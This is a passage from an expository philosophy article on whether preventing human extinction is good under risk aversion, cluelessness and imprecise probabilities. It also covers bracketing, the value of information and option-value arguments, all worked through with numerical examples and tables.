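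Pettigrew endorses neither conclusion. In his original paper, he says he hopes the argument goes wrong somewhere but has not found where, and in the revised version he is agnostic. He wants people to think harder about risk, but does not want them to change where they donate.

Caution can also favour preventing extinction. Pettigrew notes that Buchak argued in a 2019 lecture that we should put averting extinction ahead of improving the health of people alive now, but put their health ahead of improving the chances of a wonderful long-term future. The cautious choice depends on which outcomes are worst. If extinction is the worst outcome, caution favours preventing it, but in Pettigrew's model a long miserable future is far worse.

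### Replies to the argument

One reply is that a happy future should be given a higher value, because art, science and other achievements might make it better without making a miserable future worse. Pettigrew calculates that, with an exponent of 1.5, these achievements would have to make the happy future more than 2.5 times as valuable to reverse the result. With an exponent of 1.6, even making it eight times as valuable would not reverse the result. For any exponent of 1.5 or more, changing the probability of extinction does not change which charity is better.

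The result is less secure if the donations also improve the future that humanity would have if it survives. With an exponent of 1.5, a fairly small improvement puts the Happy Future Fund ahead, even if the Quiet End Foundation spends part of its money on the same thing. For a more cautious donor, the improvement would have to be much larger.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) argue in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* that someone who fears a miserable future can work directly against its likely causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever one's attitude to risk, they argue, shifting a given amount of probability from miserable futures to good or middling ones is better than shifting it to extinction. This doesn't show that working against those causes would reduce the chance of misery as much as hastening extinction would, but they also argue that any realistic attempt to hasten extinction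 would make a miserable future more likely.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also describe a puzzle for Buchak's theory. Suppose there is a 70% chance that civilisations on Earth and a nearby planet will all become utopias, and a 30% chance that they will all become dystopias. A utopia is worth +100, a dystopia −100 and an empty planet 0. Someone who squares probabilities values the gamble on one planet at −2, and so would rather both planets were empty. If humanity dies out now, the gamble on the other planet goes ahead. If humanity waits, there is an even chance that it can prevent civilisation there before dying out itself.

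Waiting is worse for this person, with a value of −15.5, even though it might stop a gamble they want to stop. Waiting lowers the chance of a utopia from 70% to 35%, and squaring shrinks the smaller figure by a much larger proportion. As in the earlier example, a person can prefer certain extinction to a gamble and still dislike a change that makes extinction more likely.

### Whose attitude to risk should count

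The stronger version of Pettigrew's argument depends on respecting the risk attitudes of everyone affected. Pettigrew combines these attitudes into one risk function and applies it to people's total welfare. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, objects that respecting people instead means first asking how good each option is for each person, by that person's own standard.

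The two methods can give different answers. In one of Mogensen's examples, a lottery has 100 tickets, and we must choose one of two ways to share the prizes between Afryea and Beom-seok.

| Ticket drawn | Option E: Afryea / Beom-seok | Option F: Afryea / Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| 1–89 | $1m / nothing | $1m / nothing |
| 90–99 | $5m / $1m | $1m / $5m |
| 100 | nothing / $1m | $1m / nothing |

Many people in Afryea's place would prefer F, which gives her $1 million for certain. Many in Beom-seok's place would also prefer F, because a 10% chance of $5 million seems better than an 11% chance of $1 million. But whichever ticket comes up, both options give the same pair of prizes. If money benefits both people equally, total welfare is the same under either option, so a rule based only on the total gives no reason to choose F, however cautious the rule is. Mogensen concludes that such a rule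 doesn't respect Afryea's and Beom-seok's attitudes.

Asking how good an option is for each person creates another problem when the choice affects who will exist. Mogensen argues that a person has no level of welfare in a future where they never exist, so we cannot calculate how good a gamble is for someone who might never exist if we take it. We could count only people who are certain to exist, but that would leave out nearly everyone in the long-term future.

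Pettigrew replies that the only thing we need to justify to the people affected is our choice of risk function, because evidence and morality may settle the probabilities and values. Mogensen answers that a duty to justify anything to those people goes beyond producing good outcomes, which is supposed to be the only aim of the donors Pettigrew addresses. This dispute does not affect the weaker version, which relies only on the donor's own attitude.

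### Caution over many choices

Others reject Buchak's theory itself. Suppose Sheila makes a second choice, between seeing 49 other new species for certain and visiting a reserve where she will see 100 if the migration has started and none if it hasn't. At the first risky reserve, she would see 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has. If she takes the safe option both times, she sees 98 species, but taking both risks would have guaranteed her 100.

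Pettigrew replies that if Sheila knows both choices are coming, she can compare the two plans and take both risks. If she doesn't know, her mistake may be no worse than those people can make when they follow expected value and receive new information between two bets.

Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that we should think about each moral decision as part of a longer series, and that all but the most cautious people would then prefer to maximise expected value every time. Take 100 independent gambles, each with a 60% chance of +1 and a 40% chance of −1. Someone who squares probabilities would reject any one of them on its own, but the whole series has only about a 2% chance of ending in a loss.

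This reasoning is weaker when the gambles' outcomes are correlated. Whether humanity's future is good or bad affects the value of every effort to prevent extinction, so a donor's 100 donations to such efforts could all do good or all do harm. Donating to other causes as well spreads the risk only if those causes matter on a similar scale.

### Wanting to make a difference

So far, caution has meant aversion to the world turning out badly. A donor may instead be averse to their own money achieving nothing or making things worse. These two kinds of caution can lead a donor to different choices because the donation is only one of the things that affect how the world turns out.

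Suppose a flood is equally likely to hit the east or west bank of a river. A rescue boat is on the east bank, where it would save ten people if the flood hit there. On the west bank it would save 11, but it can't cross in time once the flood begins. Moving it west beforehand replaces an even chance of saving ten people with an even chance of saving 11, which is better for anyone who values the lives equally, however cautious they are. But compared with leaving the boat in place, moving it has an even chance of saving ten fewer people and an even chance of saving 11 more. If the owner considers only this difference and squares the probability of the better outcome, the value of moving the boat is −10 + 0.25 × 21, or −4.75, so the owner leaves it on the east bank.

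Moving the boat is better by the test of *stochastic dominance*. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach some level. When we apply risk-weighted expected utility to the whole outcome, it always respects this test. Greaves, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, show that caution about the difference one makes can violate the test.

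Greaves and colleagues also show that this kind of caution can lead a group to defeat its own purpose. Suppose a second boat, on the west bank, would save ten people there or 11 on the east bank. If both owners are cautious in this way, neither moves, and the boats save ten people wherever the flood hits, instead of the 11 they would save if both moved. They hold that true benevolence is a desire for the world to be better, and that wanting to make a difference can conflict with that desire.

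### How this changes the value of real projects

In a 2023 report, Rethink Priorities modelled how much this kind of caution matters by comparing 12 hypothetical projects to reduce existential risk with other uses of $100 million. To avoid relying on guesses about the distant future, it counted only people living in roughly the next 120 to 180 years and assumed their lives would be about as good as today's, or slightly better.

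The model has four inputs for each project: the chance that it has any effect, the chance that the effect is good, how much it lowers the risk if it works, and how much it raises the risk if it backfires. The table multiplies out the first two inputs for four of the projects. The benefit is the expected years of healthy life gained per $1,000, with no allowance for caution.

| Project | No effect | Lowers risk | Raises risk | Expected benefit | Sign with slight caution about one's own difference |
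|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 11% | 9% | 13 | Negative |
| 4 | 10% | 81% | 9% | 188 | Positive |
| 5 | 10% | 49.5% | 40.5% | 200 | Negative |
| 9 | 80% | 11% | 9% | 806 | Negative |

By comparison, giving money to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets, gains about 19 years per $1,000. Projects 4 and 5 have almost the same expected value, about ten times that of bed nets. But if the donor is even slightly averse to making things worse, project 5 is worse than doing nothing, as is every project in the model with a 45% chance of doing harm if it has any effect. Projects for which that chance is only 10% can withstand a small to moderate amount of caution, although even a little caution brings most of the plausible ones to within a factor of ten of bed nets.

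Rethink Priorities also tried a milder kind of caution, which gives a project credit for changing the probability of a catastrophe even if no catastrophe would have happened without the project. Under this approach, projects that are very likely to lower the risk keep most of their value, and a few of the plausible ones remain more than ten times as good as bed nets.

The inputs are assumptions about imaginary projects, so the table shows how sensitive the answer is rather than what any real project is worth. It also illustrates the objection by Greaves and colleagues. Project 5 might backfire, but overall it makes extinction less likely. If extinction and a good future were the only possible outcomes, the project would improve the world's prospects whatever the donor's attitude to risk. In that case, a donor who rejected it and did nothing would be like the owner who leaves the boat on the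 east bank.

### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

Stochastic dominance can also narrow the gap between cautious people and those who maximise expected value. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) points out that anyone who cares about the total value of the world is very unsure how much value it contains apart from their own choice. He proves that enough of this *background uncertainty* can make an option with higher expected value dominate the alternative, even though the uncertainty is the same for every option. Every cautious person whose attitude to risk respects dominance then has to choose that option.

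Suppose we add an uncertain background value to the survival gamble from the start of this section, and that this value follows a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve that falls away exponentially on both sides. If its standard deviation is above about 350, survival dominates extinction. For any given level, the 60% chance of adding 100 then raises the probability that the total exceeds that level by more than the 40% chance of losing 100 lowers it. Someone who squares probabilities preferred extinction when considering the gamble alone, but must now prefer survival.

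The shape of the background matters as well as its width. If the background follows a bell curve, survival never dominates, because the gamble always makes the very worst totals slightly more likely.

Background uncertainty has much less effect when an option's expected value comes from a tiny chance of an enormous gain. Both gambles in the table have an expected value of 2, and the alternative is 1 for certain.

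| Gamble | Background standard deviation needed for the gamble to dominate |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 chance of 4 | about 2.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 chance of 2,000 | about 1,800 |

Tarsney welcomes this difference and proposes that a choice is rational as long as no other option dominates it. We would then usually have to maximise expected value in ordinary choices, but could refuse to give up a large and likely benefit for a tiny chance of an astronomical one.

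Preventing extinction is a hard case for this approach. The background has to be independent of the choice and its results, so most of it would have to come from outside humanity's future, such as life elsewhere in the universe. It would also have to be several times as uncertain as the future at stake. Even then, the background and that future may not be independent, because doubt about how much suffering matters affects the value of both. One donor also usually has only a tiny chance of changing whether humanity survives, so background uncertainty may do little to rule out caution. It doesn't affect a donor who cares only about the difference they make, because that donor leaves the background out of the calculation.

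## What to do when the sign cannot be estimated

If we know that the probability q of a good future is 70%, we can calculate whether an effort to secure humanity's survival has positive expected value, even though we can't tell whether survival will turn out well. The decision is harder when no figure for q seems justified. Some philosophers then assume an even chance. Others use a range of probabilities, or leave out the effects they can't judge. Their critics reply that we should act on our best guess.

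### Ignorance as an even chance

*Axiological Cluelessness*, by Nicholas Kruus, considers the case where good and bad outcomes are equally likely. Suppose we know nothing about whether the world will be good or bad thousands or millions of years from now. Then we have no reason to think any good future is more likely than an equally bad one, so we give them equal probability, and the expected value of the long-term future is zero, however much is at stake. Similarly, a fair coin toss to win or lose a billion dollars has a lower expected value than a bet with a 90% chance of winning ten dollars and a 10% chance of losing ten.

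Preventing extinction would still save the people alive at the time. To estimate how much that is worth, Kruus returns to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's programme to cut biological extinction risk by 1%. He replaces their 10¹⁶ future years of life with 50 years for each of the 8 billion people alive now, which is 25,000 times fewer. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three models of the risk each give a low and a high cost estimate. Kruus reports that with his smaller count, five of these six estimates exceed the $100 that the best global health charities spend to save a year of life.

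The published costs are too low, apparently because the calculation leaves out the 1%, as if the programme removed the whole risk. With 25,000 times fewer years to save, each year should cost 25,000 times as much. The table shows the lowest estimate from each model.

| Highest risk per century in the model | Original cost per year of life | Cost under ignorance, as published | Original cost × 25,000 |
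|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.125 | $32 | about $3,100 |
| 0.014% | $18 | $4,509 | about $450,000 |
| 0.008% | $31 | $7,891 | about $780,000 |

On the corrected figures, the charities do better on all six estimates, so the correction strengthens Kruus's conclusion.

Kruus's result for people who know a little about the future is weaker than he reports. He says a 50.1% chance of a mostly good future is enough for the programme to beat the charities on four of the six estimates, but in his model, where futures range evenly from all good lives to all bad ones, it takes about an 81% chance. At 50.1%, the expected surplus of good years over bad ones is only about a thousandth of the original total, so each year costs about a thousand times as much as in the original estimates, and even the cheapest comes to more than $100.

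Kruus calculates how likely a good future must be for the long term to be worth at least 10¹⁴ good lives, the lowest figure he found in arguments for its astronomical value. With a future population of 10¹⁸, a 50.01% chance is enough, and with 10²⁴, 50.00000001% is enough. An equally small shift below 50% would make the expected value astronomically negative. The expected value is therefore zero only if good and bad futures are exactly equally likely, and with a large enough population, the slightest evidence either way would move it far from zero.

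### Whether forecasting failures justify 50%

Kruus's main evidence for ignorance is forecasters' track record. Philip Tetlock studied experts' political and economic forecasts for 20 years and found that their accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead. Some demographers think nobody should forecast population more than about 30 years ahead. Even the most accurate forecasters' predictions have about twice as much error a year before an event as just before it. Kruus expects these forecasters' accuracy to fall to chance within a century. He also cites the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that history depends on the growth of knowledge, which nobody can predict because anyone who could predict a discovery would already have made it.

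Nobody has measured the accuracy of the best forecasters over several decades, so the estimate for a century is an extrapolation. Forecasting records also mostly cover specific events and quantities, and lasting tendencies can be easier to predict. Someone who can't forecast the weather on a particular day ten years from now can still expect July in London to be warmer than January. The argument that powerful agents will mostly create what they want relies on such a tendency. Kruus considers a similar claim, that human biology keeps most lives from being bad, and answers that animals and digital minds may be different. That is a reason to doubt the tendency, but it doesn't show that good and bad futures are equally likely.

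The step from ignorance to 50% uses the *principle of indifference*, which assigns possibilities equal probability when we have no more reason to believe one than another. The result can depend on how we divide the possibilities. If someone is about to take a book from an unfamiliar shelf, the probability that it is red is one half if we divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", but one tenth if we divide them into ten colours.

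Kruus replies that the future has a natural division, because every possible utopia has an equally plausible dystopia as its exact counterpart. But if a very good future needs more things to go right than a very bad one, the two aren't exact counterparts.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

*Cluelessness* means having no adequate basis for judging whether an act's total effects are good or bad. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, retells a priest's story that his predecessor once saved a boy from drowning in the Danube, and that the boy was Adolf Hitler. Small acts can have large effects too. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, gives the example of helping an old woman across the road. This slightly delays other people, which changes when some of them conceive and therefore which children they have, so everything those children do is partly a result of the help.

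These effects don't fade with time, and they are unlikely to cancel out. If 10,000 independent effects are each equally likely to add or subtract one unit, the total will on average be about 80 units from zero. But they cancel in expected value, since for every story in which helping the woman leads to the birth of a dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. Greaves calls this *simple cluelessness* and thinks it is harmless, because the principle of indifference is reliable when the stories match exactly.

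*Complex cluelessness* arises when we have reasons to expect an act's indirect effects to be good, different reasons to expect them to be bad, and no clear way to weigh them. Mosquito nets save children from malaria, for example, but they may also increase the population, which could strain resources or speed up innovation. Foreign funding may also make citizens less likely to demand health care from their governments. The arguments that the world has too many people are not symmetrical with the arguments that it has too few. Greaves concludes that inconclusive arguments on both sides don't justify giving each side a probability of 50%.

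Preventing extinction looks like a complex case, because optimists point to what agents will want, pessimists point to how people treat farmed animals, and these arguments do not mirror each other. If the case is complex, Kruus's symmetric distribution applies the principle of indifference where Greaves says it fails. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. If that is right, we could not rely on the principle even when helping someone across the road.

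Greaves is unsure how much complex cluelessness matters. Choosing a job, having a child and going to war all involve conflicting reasons that nobody knows how to weigh, yet most people make such choices without feeling paralysed. She suggests that people may worry too much about the same problem when they give to charity, or that something else causes their worry.

### Probabilities as ranges

*Imprecise probabilities* are one way to represent complex cluelessness. They replace a single probability with all those that fit the evidence. Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing red is one third, but that of drawing black could be anything from zero to two thirds. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability of black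 justifies both preferences, because the first implies that black is less likely than red and the second implies that it is more likely.

Suppose G and B are both 100, extinction counts as zero, and the evidence allows any value of q from 40% to 70%. The value of survival then ranges from −20 to +40. Whether to make an effort that raises the chance of survival depends on which decision rule is used.

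| Rule | Verdict on the effort |
|---|---|
| Choose one probability and maximise expected value | Make it if the chosen q is above 50% |
| Reject an option only if another is better at every probability (*maximality*) | Making it and not making it are both permissible |
| Accept an option only if no other is better at any probability | Neither choice is permissible |
| Compare the lowest expected values (*maxmin*) | Don't make it, because survival could be worth −20 |
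| Compare the midpoints of the ranges | Make it, because the midpoint is +10 |

Greaves also considers a rule under which it is indeterminate whether either choice is permissible. She thinks this rule best captures the discomfort people feel, because they want to make a permissible choice and there is no fact about which choice that is.

Mogensen considers maximality plausible enough that we can't rule it out. Maxmin, by contrast, requires everyone to act as if the most pessimistic estimate were correct. But maximality also has faults, such as permitting us to pass up a guaranteed profit. Suppose we think a team's chance of winning is between 30% and 70%. One bet pays $15 if the team wins and costs $10 if it loses, and another pays $15 if the team loses and costs $10 if it wins. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Yet each bet on its own has an expected value between −$2.50 and +$7.50,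 so maximality permits us to refuse one and then the other.

Maximality can also permit an option that is never the best. Suppose we must choose between betting that the future will be good, betting that it will be bad, and paying 5 for nothing. Each bet wins or loses 100. If the probability q of a good future is between 40% and 70%, the bet on a good future has an expected value between −20 and +40, and the bet on a bad one between −40 and +20. For any q, at least one bet is worth zero or more, so paying 5 is never the best option. But neither bet is better than paying 5 throughout the range, so maximality permits paying it.

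### Malaria nets or wishes

Mogensen uses maximality to compare two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on each wish it grants to a critically ill child. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a young child's life for about $4,500. If only the direct effects counted, giving to the Against Malaria Foundation would clearly be better.

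Studies disagree about whether saving children makes the population grow, since parents may respond by having fewer. It is also unclear whether growth would be good, and any change in population, the environment or technology could slightly alter the risk of extinction. On Bostrom's larger estimates of how many people could live in the future, changing that risk by even a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would outweigh all the lives the nets save directly. Mogensen concludes that some reasonable probabilities favour Make-A-Wish, so under maximality an impartial donor may give to either charity.

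He expects the same problem to affect efforts to prevent extinction, because nobody can observe whether they improve the distant future. He can't prove that the range of reasonable probabilities is wide enough, but relies on the intuition that it is. Adding more options could also change the result. If population growth is the worry, funding family planning might be better than granting wishes. Maximality might still permit Make-A-Wish, but a stricter rule that permits only options that are best at some probability might exclude it.

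Mogensen is inclined to believe that the nets are better, but says he doesn't know how to defend that belief with a decision theory that takes the uncertainty seriously. Others think the conclusion is so implausible that one of the premises must be false. Anthony DiGiovanni replies that we can't simply see which act has the best total consequences, so we can't be more confident in a ranking than in the estimates behind it.

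### Outcomes nobody has thought of

If we give q a range of values, we still assume that we can list the possible futures. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that we can't. *Unawareness* means that we have never thought of some outcomes and can describe others only roughly. "Misaligned AI takes over", for example, covers futures of very different value.

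Suppose the futures we can describe have 70% of the probability and an average value of +20. The other 30% belongs to futures nobody has thought of. If their average value could be anything from −100 to +100, survival is worth between −16 and +44, and we can't tell whether it is good. If their average is between −40 and +40, survival is worth between +2 and +26, so it is good wherever in that range the average falls. Whether the unknown futures prevent us from estimating the sign therefore depends on how good or bad they could be.

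DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets out the argument in three premises:

1. To prefer one act to another for the sake of its total consequences, we need reason to think that an ideal version of ourselves, able to work out all those consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is too rough, we have no such reason.
3. Our understanding of every act's total consequences is that rough.

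It follows that impartial concern for total consequences gives us no justification for preferring any act to any other.

DiGiovanni's evidence for the third premise is that people trying to do the most good have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their conclusions, so they are probably still missing some. The possibilities they have thought of may also be an unrepresentative sample, since people tend to notice ideas that interest them. He doesn't think the unknown effects cancel out, because each new discovery is evidence about what else we may have missed. He argues that we can trust our judgement in ordinary decisions because we understand the causes well and have often succeeded before, neither of which is true of the distant future.

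### Setting aside the unclear effects

Many people would still give to the malaria charity, because its direct benefits are clear and its distant effects are not. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) turn this intuition into a decision rule in *Bracketing Cluelessness*. In their example, nets are worth 10 to the child they save, and a wish is worth 1 to the child who receives it. Future generations lose 100 if resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The chance that resources run out is 30% if we grant the wish, but uncertain if we buy nets. Kollin and colleagues put it between 30% and 80%, but then nets could never be better than the wish for future generations. The table uses 20% to 80% instead, so that either option could be better for them.

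| | Saved child | Child with a wish | Future generations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 10 | 0 | −70 to +20 | −60 to +30 |
| Wish | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

We can't tell from the totals which option is better. *Bracketing* leaves out the future generations, because we don't know which option is better for them, and compares the options for everyone else. The nets are then better by 10 to 1. In the case of extinction, the rule would count the people alive now and leave out the long-term future if its value is unclear. In practice this is close to Kruus's result, but it doesn't require good and bad futures to be equally likely. Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours work with near-term benefits.

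They describe two versions. *Bottom-up* bracketing drops each person for whom the comparison is unclear and adds up the rest. This can go wrong, as when someone draws a ball from an urn of black and yellow balls in unknown proportions:

| Ball drawn | Option A: Anna / Ben / Carla | Option B: Anna / Ben / Carla |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1 / 10 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 20 |
| Yellow | 1 / 0 / 10 | 0 / 20 / 0 |

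We can't tell which option is better for Ben or for Carla, so under bottom-up bracketing we consider only Anna and choose A. But B produces a total of 20 whichever ball comes up, while A produces 11. Under *top-down* bracketing, we instead look for the largest groups for which we can tell which option is better. Here the largest group is all three people together, so we choose B.

The pseudonymous essay *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) defends the bottom-up version. On this view, our reasons to help come from individual people, and only Anna has a clear complaint if we choose against her.

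Both versions of bracketing can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Someone with such preferences might keep trading one option for another until they were worse off than when they started. Kollin and colleagues propose a way of making sequences of choices that prevents this, but anyone who accepts bracketing must still accept that its rankings can be cyclic.

The rule also depends on how we group the effects. In the donation example, if we treat the saved child and future generations as one unit, that unit's total is unclear, so we drop it. Only the child with a wish remains, and the rule favors Make-A-Wish. Counting each person separately avoids this grouping, but the choice of charity affects who will exist, so many future people have no counterpart to compare them with. Kollin and colleagues suggest using regions of space and time instead of people.

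### Using a best guess anyway

*Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis 2023) treats the problem as one of fragile estimates, which more evidence or thought could change a great deal. A person can put q at 55% while expecting that further study might move it anywhere between 40% and 70%. Until that happens, 55% is still the best guess, and at 55% survival is worth +10. Lewis also argues that people make better decisions when they commit to a figure. Forecasters do better than chance on hard political questions, so similar judgement should be at least slightly better than chance at comparing acts.

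DiGiovanni replies that we can't check forecasts of an act's total consequences the way we can check political forecasts. He accepts that we always have to choose something, but denies that this gives us a reason to think our choice is better than the alternatives. He treats an intuitive estimate as one more piece of evidence, and we still have to decide how much weight to give it.

West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, proposes that new arguments often change our minds by putting together relevant facts we already knew. On this account, our estimates are the unfinished results of a long calculation, and unawareness looks more like ordinary limited thinking than a special reason to suspend judgement. But the account doesn't show whether finishing the calculation would raise or lower the estimate.

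When people use best guesses, a small difference in judgement can reverse a very large decision. With G and B at 100, survival is worth +2 if q is 51% and −2 if q is 49%. Two careful people with the same evidence could therefore reach opposite conclusions about preventing extinction, and neither might be able to show that the other had made a mistake.

Maximality has its own sharp boundary. If q lies between 50.1% and 70%, survival is better at every probability, but lowering the bottom of the range to 49.9% removes that verdict completely. Magnus Vinding argues in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026) that preferences should come in degrees. One measure he discusses divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. If survival is worth −20 to +40 and extinction is worth zero, the result is 10/30, or about 0.33. If survival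 is worth +20 to +40, the result is 3. The measure is useful only if we can say where the ranges end, and a single number may hide how arbitrary those endpoints are.

### When suspending judgement gives no guidance

If no act is better than any other, we seem to lose nothing by ignoring the argument. Crisford (2026) defends this response in *A case for ignoring unawareness*. DiGiovanni answers that only impartial concern for total consequences stops giving guidance. We can still have reasons to be honest or compassionate, and the argument would then be a reason to act on those. Anyone who accepts this answer must also accept that total consequences give no reason to prefer preventing human extinction to doing nothing.

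The conclusion may be too sweeping even if probabilities are imprecise. In *Results*, Aldred and Tremlett (2026) describe a competition that the Effective Altruism Forum ran in August 2026 for replies to DiGiovanni's argument. Elliott Thornley won with an essay showing that we can rule out some options. In the example of paying 5 for nothing, we could instead toss a fair coin to decide which bet to take. The coin toss has an expected value of zero whatever q is, so it is better than losing 5. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, replied that we may have little reason to choose any of the options that remain. For example, staying at a fairly responsible AI company might be best on one reasonable estimate and terrible on another that favours campaigning for a pause.

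Aldred and Tremlett report that the 76 entries did not significantly change the judges' minds. But the judges, Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni, had all published work developing the arguments being criticized, so their verdict isn't an independent test of the replies.

### Efforts that are better at every estimate

A single clear exception would refute the claim that no act is better than any other. In *The Train to Arbitraryland*, Buhler (2026) suggests starting with a simple imaginary case, such as a button that is certain to cause a catastrophe, and adding realistic complications one at a time. This could show where a justified preference becomes arbitrary, and whether that happens before we reach any real decision. Buhler does not claim to have found a real exception.

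Redirecting efforts are a natural option. With p at 90% and G and B at 100, raising q by one percentage point is worth 1.8 whether q starts at 40% or 70%. Kruus also notes that preventing vast suffering could remain extremely valuable even if the future's expected value is zero. But it may be harder than preventing extinction, and the argument would then rely more on tiny chances of enormous benefits.

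The formula assumes that the effort raises q. If a project might change q by anything from −0.1 to +0.2, its value runs from −0.18 to +0.36, and we again cannot tell whether it is positive or negative. DiGiovanni thinks real projects, including work to make AI safe, are like this because we understand neither how good the resulting futures would be nor how reliably a project leads to them. To reject his conclusion on these grounds, one has to name a project and show that its chance of helping outweighs its chance of backfiring on every reasonable estimate.

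## Waiting, learning and acting alongside others

Someone who doesn't know whether an effort would help or harm may be able to investigate before acting. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how reliable the evidence will be and how much would be lost by waiting. It also depends on who else could act, because holding back achieves little if somebody else goes ahead.

### Learning the sign first

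Suppose an effort has a 60% chance of gaining m and a 40% chance of losing m. Acting now has an expected value of 0.6m − 0.4m, or 0.2m. If we could first learn whether the effort would gain or lose, we would act only if it would gain, and the expected value would be 0.6m. Learning this first is therefore worth up to 0.4m, twice the expected value of acting now.

Economists call this difference the *expected value of perfect information*. It is an upper limit on what any study can be worth, and, as *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* points out, information has value only if it changes the decision. If the effort gains a with probability q and otherwise loses b, perfect information is worth

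**the smaller of q × a and (1 − q) × b.**

The information saves us the expected loss if we would otherwise act, or lets us collect the expected gain if we would otherwise do nothing. With equal stakes, it is worth 0.5m when q is 50% and 0.05m when q is 95%. The calculation needs a value for q, so it doesn't help someone too clueless to give one.

Real studies are sometimes wrong. The table assumes a study is equally reliable whether the effort is good or bad. The last column shows how much a delay can reduce the effort's effect, whether good or bad, before acting now becomes better than waiting.

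| Chance that the study is right | Value of following its result | Value of the study | Largest acceptable loss from delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2m | 0 | 0% |
| 70% | 0.3m | 0.1m | 33% |
| 80% | 0.4m | 0.2m | 50% |
| 90% | 0.5m | 0.3m | 60% |
| 100% | 0.6m | 0.4m | 67% |

A study that is right 60% of the time would not improve our decision here. Even after an unfavourable result, the effort would be as likely to help as to harm, so we would have no reason to drop it.

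Delay is especially harmful when the disaster could happen before the study ends. If the disaster has a 10% chance of happening each year, even perfect information is worth waiting for only if it arrives within about ten years.

Research may also answer only part of the question. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs*, which is about chemical testing, includes both this limit and the losses caused by delay. Toxicity tests can show how poisonous a chemical is, but not how much of it people take in. Similarly, a better estimate of the risk from asteroids would not tell us whether humanity's future will be good.

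Health economists calculate these values for real programmes. *The cost-effectiveness of a theory-based online health behaviour intervention* evaluates U@Uni, a programme for new university students in Britain. Perfect information was worth £39 per student, or about £18 million for one year's intake, for deciding whether to develop and run the programme. The most important unknowns were how much the programme increased exercise and how many non-smokers would start smoking without it. Perfect information was worth only £1.71 per student for deciding whether to roll the programme out.

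### Choices that cannot be undone

Waiting is more valuable when an action is irreversible, because we can't use what we learn afterwards to correct it. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) applied this idea to the development of natural areas.

OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the concept with a forest that people can keep or clear for farming. Suppose farming is worth 80 in the first period and 120 in the second. Keeping the forest is worth 20 in the first period and either 300 or 40, with equal probability, in the second. We learn which before the second period begins.

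| Plan | If the forest proves valuable | If it doesn't | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear it now | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Keep it for good | 320 | 60 | 190 |
| Keep it now and decide later | 320 | 140 | 230 |

If we had to choose now between clearing the forest and keeping it for good, we would clear it. But keeping it and deciding later is better than either. The *quasi-option value* is the value of learning, given that we keep the forest for now. Without new information, the best we could expect after keeping it is 190, so learning adds 40.

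Investors use a similar measure: the value of waiting minus the value of the best choice if we had to decide now or never. In this example it is 230 − 200, or 30. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the two measures are equivalent, but Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that they differ. Neither measure requires us to dislike risk, since both are calculated using expected value.

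Waiting has no such value if nothing more will be learned, and it can also have irreversible effects. The OECD gives the example of climate change, where postponing emissions cuts avoids unrecoverable spending but allows the planet to keep warming.

Economists have rarely estimated how large quasi-option value is in practice. OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which quasi-option value justified keeping more forest, but mattered much less than how researchers valued the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. In a small survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the value people placed on waiting a year to learn more was over 75% of what they would pay for the cleanup.

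### Leaving the decision to later generations

Human extinction is irreversible, so preventing it seems to keep our options open, as keeping the forest does. If humanity survives, later generations can work out whether its future is worth having. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom argued that because we are unsure of our ultimate aims, we should preserve humanity's ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. MacAskill added in 2014 that as long as humanity exists, it has the option of letting itself die out. This is the *option value argument* for reducing extinction risk.

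To see how much the argument has to achieve, suppose q is 60%, G is 100, B is 200 and extinction counts as zero. Survival is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200, or −20. Now suppose later generations recognise a share c of the bad futures in time and bring their value to zero, perhaps by choosing not to settle space. Survival is then worth

60 − (1 − c) × 80,

which is positive if c is above 25%. The option to correct a bad future can therefore change the sign, but only if people would use it in at least a quarter of the bad futures.

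Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long-Term Future*, doubts that people would correct a bad future. They would have to be both able and willing to change course, and a future with such people would probably be good anyway. Suppose that 40 of every 100 futures are bad, and that people are able and willing to change course in 25 of the 100. If the same share held among the bad futures, people would correct 10 of them, just enough to bring the value of survival up to zero. But if 24 of those 25 futures are good in any case, people correct only one bad future, and survival is still worth −18.

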